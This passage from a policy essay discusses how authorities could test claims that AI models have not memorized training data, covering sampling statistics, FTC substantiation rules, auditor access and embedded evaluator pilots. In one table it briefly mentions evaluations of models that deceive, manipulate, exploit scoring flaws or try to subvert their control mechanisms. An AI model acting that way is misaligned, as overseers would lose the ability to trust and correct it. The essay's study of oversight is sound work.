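A developer that tested 10,000 passages could truthfully say that it found no memorization, but an authority should record the result as "at most 0.03 percent of passages, with this method". The method should be included because the bound accounts only for luck in choosing the passages, not for a weak test. Longer prompts might have extracted some of the same 10,000 passages.

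Random sampling can miss personal details, just as it can miss a memorized novel. Suppose the training data include the phone numbers of 100,000 private individuals, each in one passage. A random sample of 10,000 passages has only about a 0.5 percent chance of including any of them, so a model that had memorized every number would still almost certainly pass.

Repeated text causes a similar problem. If 1,000 song verses each appear 1,000 times, they account for a million of the 200 billion passages, and the sample has about a 5 percent chance of including any of them. If the developer removed duplicates before drawing the sample, the chance is close to zero, even though these verses are among the text the model is most likely to have memorized.

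An auditor can fix this by sampling each kind of text separately. If the auditor draws 3,000 of the 100,000 phone numbers and extracts none, the upper bound is 0.1 percent of the numbers, or about 100 people. This is far more informative than a bound of 60 million passages of unknown content, and it takes less than a third as many tests. Since the EDPB's standard protects every individual, it makes sense to test all 100,000 numbers. With 50 tokens of prompt and 50 of output for each, the full test would use 10 million tokens and cost $100 at an assumed price of $10 per million.

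### Who should have to prove the claim

Outsiders can rarely run these tests in full, because the developer holds the training data and often the weights. That is one reason to put the burden of proof on the developer, and another is that the developer chose to make the claim. The EDPB's opinion does this for claims of anonymity. Under the opinion, authorities should expect by default that a model trained on personal data needs a thorough evaluation before anyone can call it anonymous.

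US advertising law is a useful comparison because it puts the burden on the company without demanding certainty. Under the FTC's policy, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before it publishes the claim. If the advertisement does not promise a particular level of support, what counts as reasonable depends on six factors:

- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
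- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of obtaining evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts consider reasonable

Under these factors, a claim that a hospital's model doesn't reveal patients' diagnoses would need more support than a claim that a recipe assistant doesn't repeat cookbooks.

Under the FTC's policy, a company that had no reasonable basis for a claim when it made it has broken the law, even if later tests support the claim. This gives companies a reason to test claims before making them. The FTC may consider later evidence when it decides whether to bring a case or how broad an order should be, but it won't wait for a company to produce that evidence.

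The FTC applied the requirement to a claim about broad training data in April 2025. Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text, had said it used varied sources, such as Wikipedia entries and blog posts, to make the product more accurate for ordinary users. It advertised 98 percent accuracy. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic text, and that independent testing had found 53 percent accuracy on general content.

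The FTC's final order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It also requires the company to keep that evidence and file compliance reports. According to CyberScoop, Workado must consider all the relevant evidence, not just one favorable test. The company settled without formally acknowledging wrongdoing.

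The FTC's complaint was that the training had not been broad, so the case doesn't show that broad training fails to improve accuracy. It does show that when a developer says breadth makes its model safe, a regulator should check whether the training was broad as well as whether the model is safe. The regulator can start by asking what is in the training data.

The comparison has limits because the FTC's policy covers advertisements to consumers, not comments to a government office that can ask follow-up questions. Public consultations also depend on people who have opinions but no data, and penalizing every unsupported sentence would discourage them. An authority can instead treat an untested claim as a hypothesis and say so in its report.

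Authorities should also say in advance what evidence they will accept. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that standards for evidence about AI performance were still developing, but it expected them to require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

Once a developer has produced sound tests, anyone who claims its model has memorized a particular book should also bring evidence, as GEMA did when it obtained song lyrics from OpenAI's chatbot.

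### Access for auditors

To test properly for memorization, an auditor needs more access than a chatbot account provides. Most useful are the probabilities that the model gives to each token, which let the auditor score a passage in one step rather than in what could be thousands of attempts. The auditor also needs a version of the model without output filters, and a way to search the training data, both to count copies of a passage and to check that the control passages are not in it.

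An auditor could do all of this without taking the weights away, either by working on the developer's premises or by sending the developer a sealed list of test passages. Several AI companies agreed to give evaluators access in 2026, though for other purposes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR and three other organizations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe the terms for two of those three.

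| Evaluator | Access | Stated subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at four companies | Most capable internal models in early 2026 | Risks from misaligned AI agents that the companies use themselves |
| METR, at Anthropic | Employee-like, from October 2026 | Anthropic's models and safety practices |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | A handful of models for six weeks, from December 2026 | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and the exploitation of flaws in scoring |
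| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with agreed limits | Whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that align or control them |

Memorization is not among the stated subjects. OpenAI's description of outside testing of GPT-5 also omits it, listing areas that include deception, laboratory work and cyberattacks.

External auditors may not fill the gap either. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The promises are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, and the list of deadlines does not mention memorization. "Model safety" could include it, but a copyright or data protection authority that wants an answer should ask about memorization explicitly.

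The agreements still offer terms worth copying. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. With this information, a regulator can tell a test that found nothing from a test that the company did not allow.

Other terms would hinder an audit of memorization. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI must approve the staff who take part. NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the program appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots but agreed that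 they fell short of the promise. Transluce also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to embedded evaluators on broader grounds. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should be independent and hold no equity in the company, but financial independence does not prevent Anthropic from revoking access. A regulator could address this by appointing the auditor or making access a legal duty. Similarly, the FTC considers the findings of industry self-regulatory bodies but makes its own decision.

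### Protection for outside researchers

Much of the evidence about commercial models comes from researchers who had no agreement with the developer. They take a legal risk. Hamburg's data protection authority has suggested that bypassing a developer's safeguards might be a crime under German law. A developer can also close researchers' accounts if they break its terms of use. If only approved evaluators may test a model, the developer has a say in who can contradict its claims.

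An authority could reduce the risk by stating that it won't act against people who test in good faith, keep any personal data they find to a minimum and notify the developer before publishing. It could also ask developers to make the same promise in their terms of use. The researchers who extracted novels from four commercial products in 2025 gave the companies 90 days' notice before publishing. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants its assessors to follow the principle of allowing time to fix problems before publication. A fixed period is reasonable, but an open-ended one would let a company delay bad news indefinitely.

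### Cost, secrecy, false alarms and proportion

The computing for these tests is cheap, even for a small developer. Testing 10,000 training passages and 10,000 controls takes about 2 million tokens, or $20 at the price assumed earlier. Finding good controls and searching the training data take staff time, which is a heavier burden for small companies than for large ones. Many small developers adapt another company's model, so the original developer could test the broad training data and the small developer only what it added. A company that makes no claim has no duty to substantiate one. It can honestly answer "We have not measured this," and an authority can then decide whether the risk justifies a test.

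Trade secrets are a more serious difficulty. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as training information, is commercially sensitive. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at the company, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could still state its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers couldn't check much of the reasoning.

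Results on memorization should be easier to publish. Knowing that a model can recite a third of a certain novel doesn't help a competitor build a better model. It may help the novel's publisher in a lawsuit, but that doesn't make it a trade secret. For the training data itself, authorities can follow the example of the FTC, which normally requests evidence from individual companies in private. The FTC used to question whole industries publicly, but stopped because this was costly and did little or nothing to help enforcement.

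False alarms become likely when an auditor tests many works. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, a model that had memorized none of 1,000 books would appear to have memorized about ten of them. Cooper and colleagues point out that their guarantee limits errors for each text separately, not across a whole list. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent, an auditor could lower the rate for each book to 0.005 percent, which would require about 20,000 controls. With fewer controls, the auditor could instead retest each flagged book on different passages.

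The last objection is that the effort may be out of proportion to the harm. *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, makes this argument about health claims for breakfast cereals. The claims would have done little harm if wrong, and the public gained a great deal from hearing them, so demanding strict proof might have kept useful information from consumers. Developers could likewise say that a memorized paragraph from a cookbook hurts nobody, and that looking for it delays useful products.

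Thorough tests are probably unnecessary for much of the training data. The FTC's factors already allow for this, since they include the consequences of a false claim and the cost of checking it. An authority could accept a small random sample for ordinary web text and require thorough tests for health records, private contact details and works whose owners have complained. It could also ignore passages that nobody could extract with a realistic number of attempts, unless the law treats a copy in the weights as an infringement in itself. But it can't judge the harm from the average rate alone, because a rate of 0.03 percent may mean millions of software licenses or the addresses of people in hiding. Someone has to read the passages to find out which.
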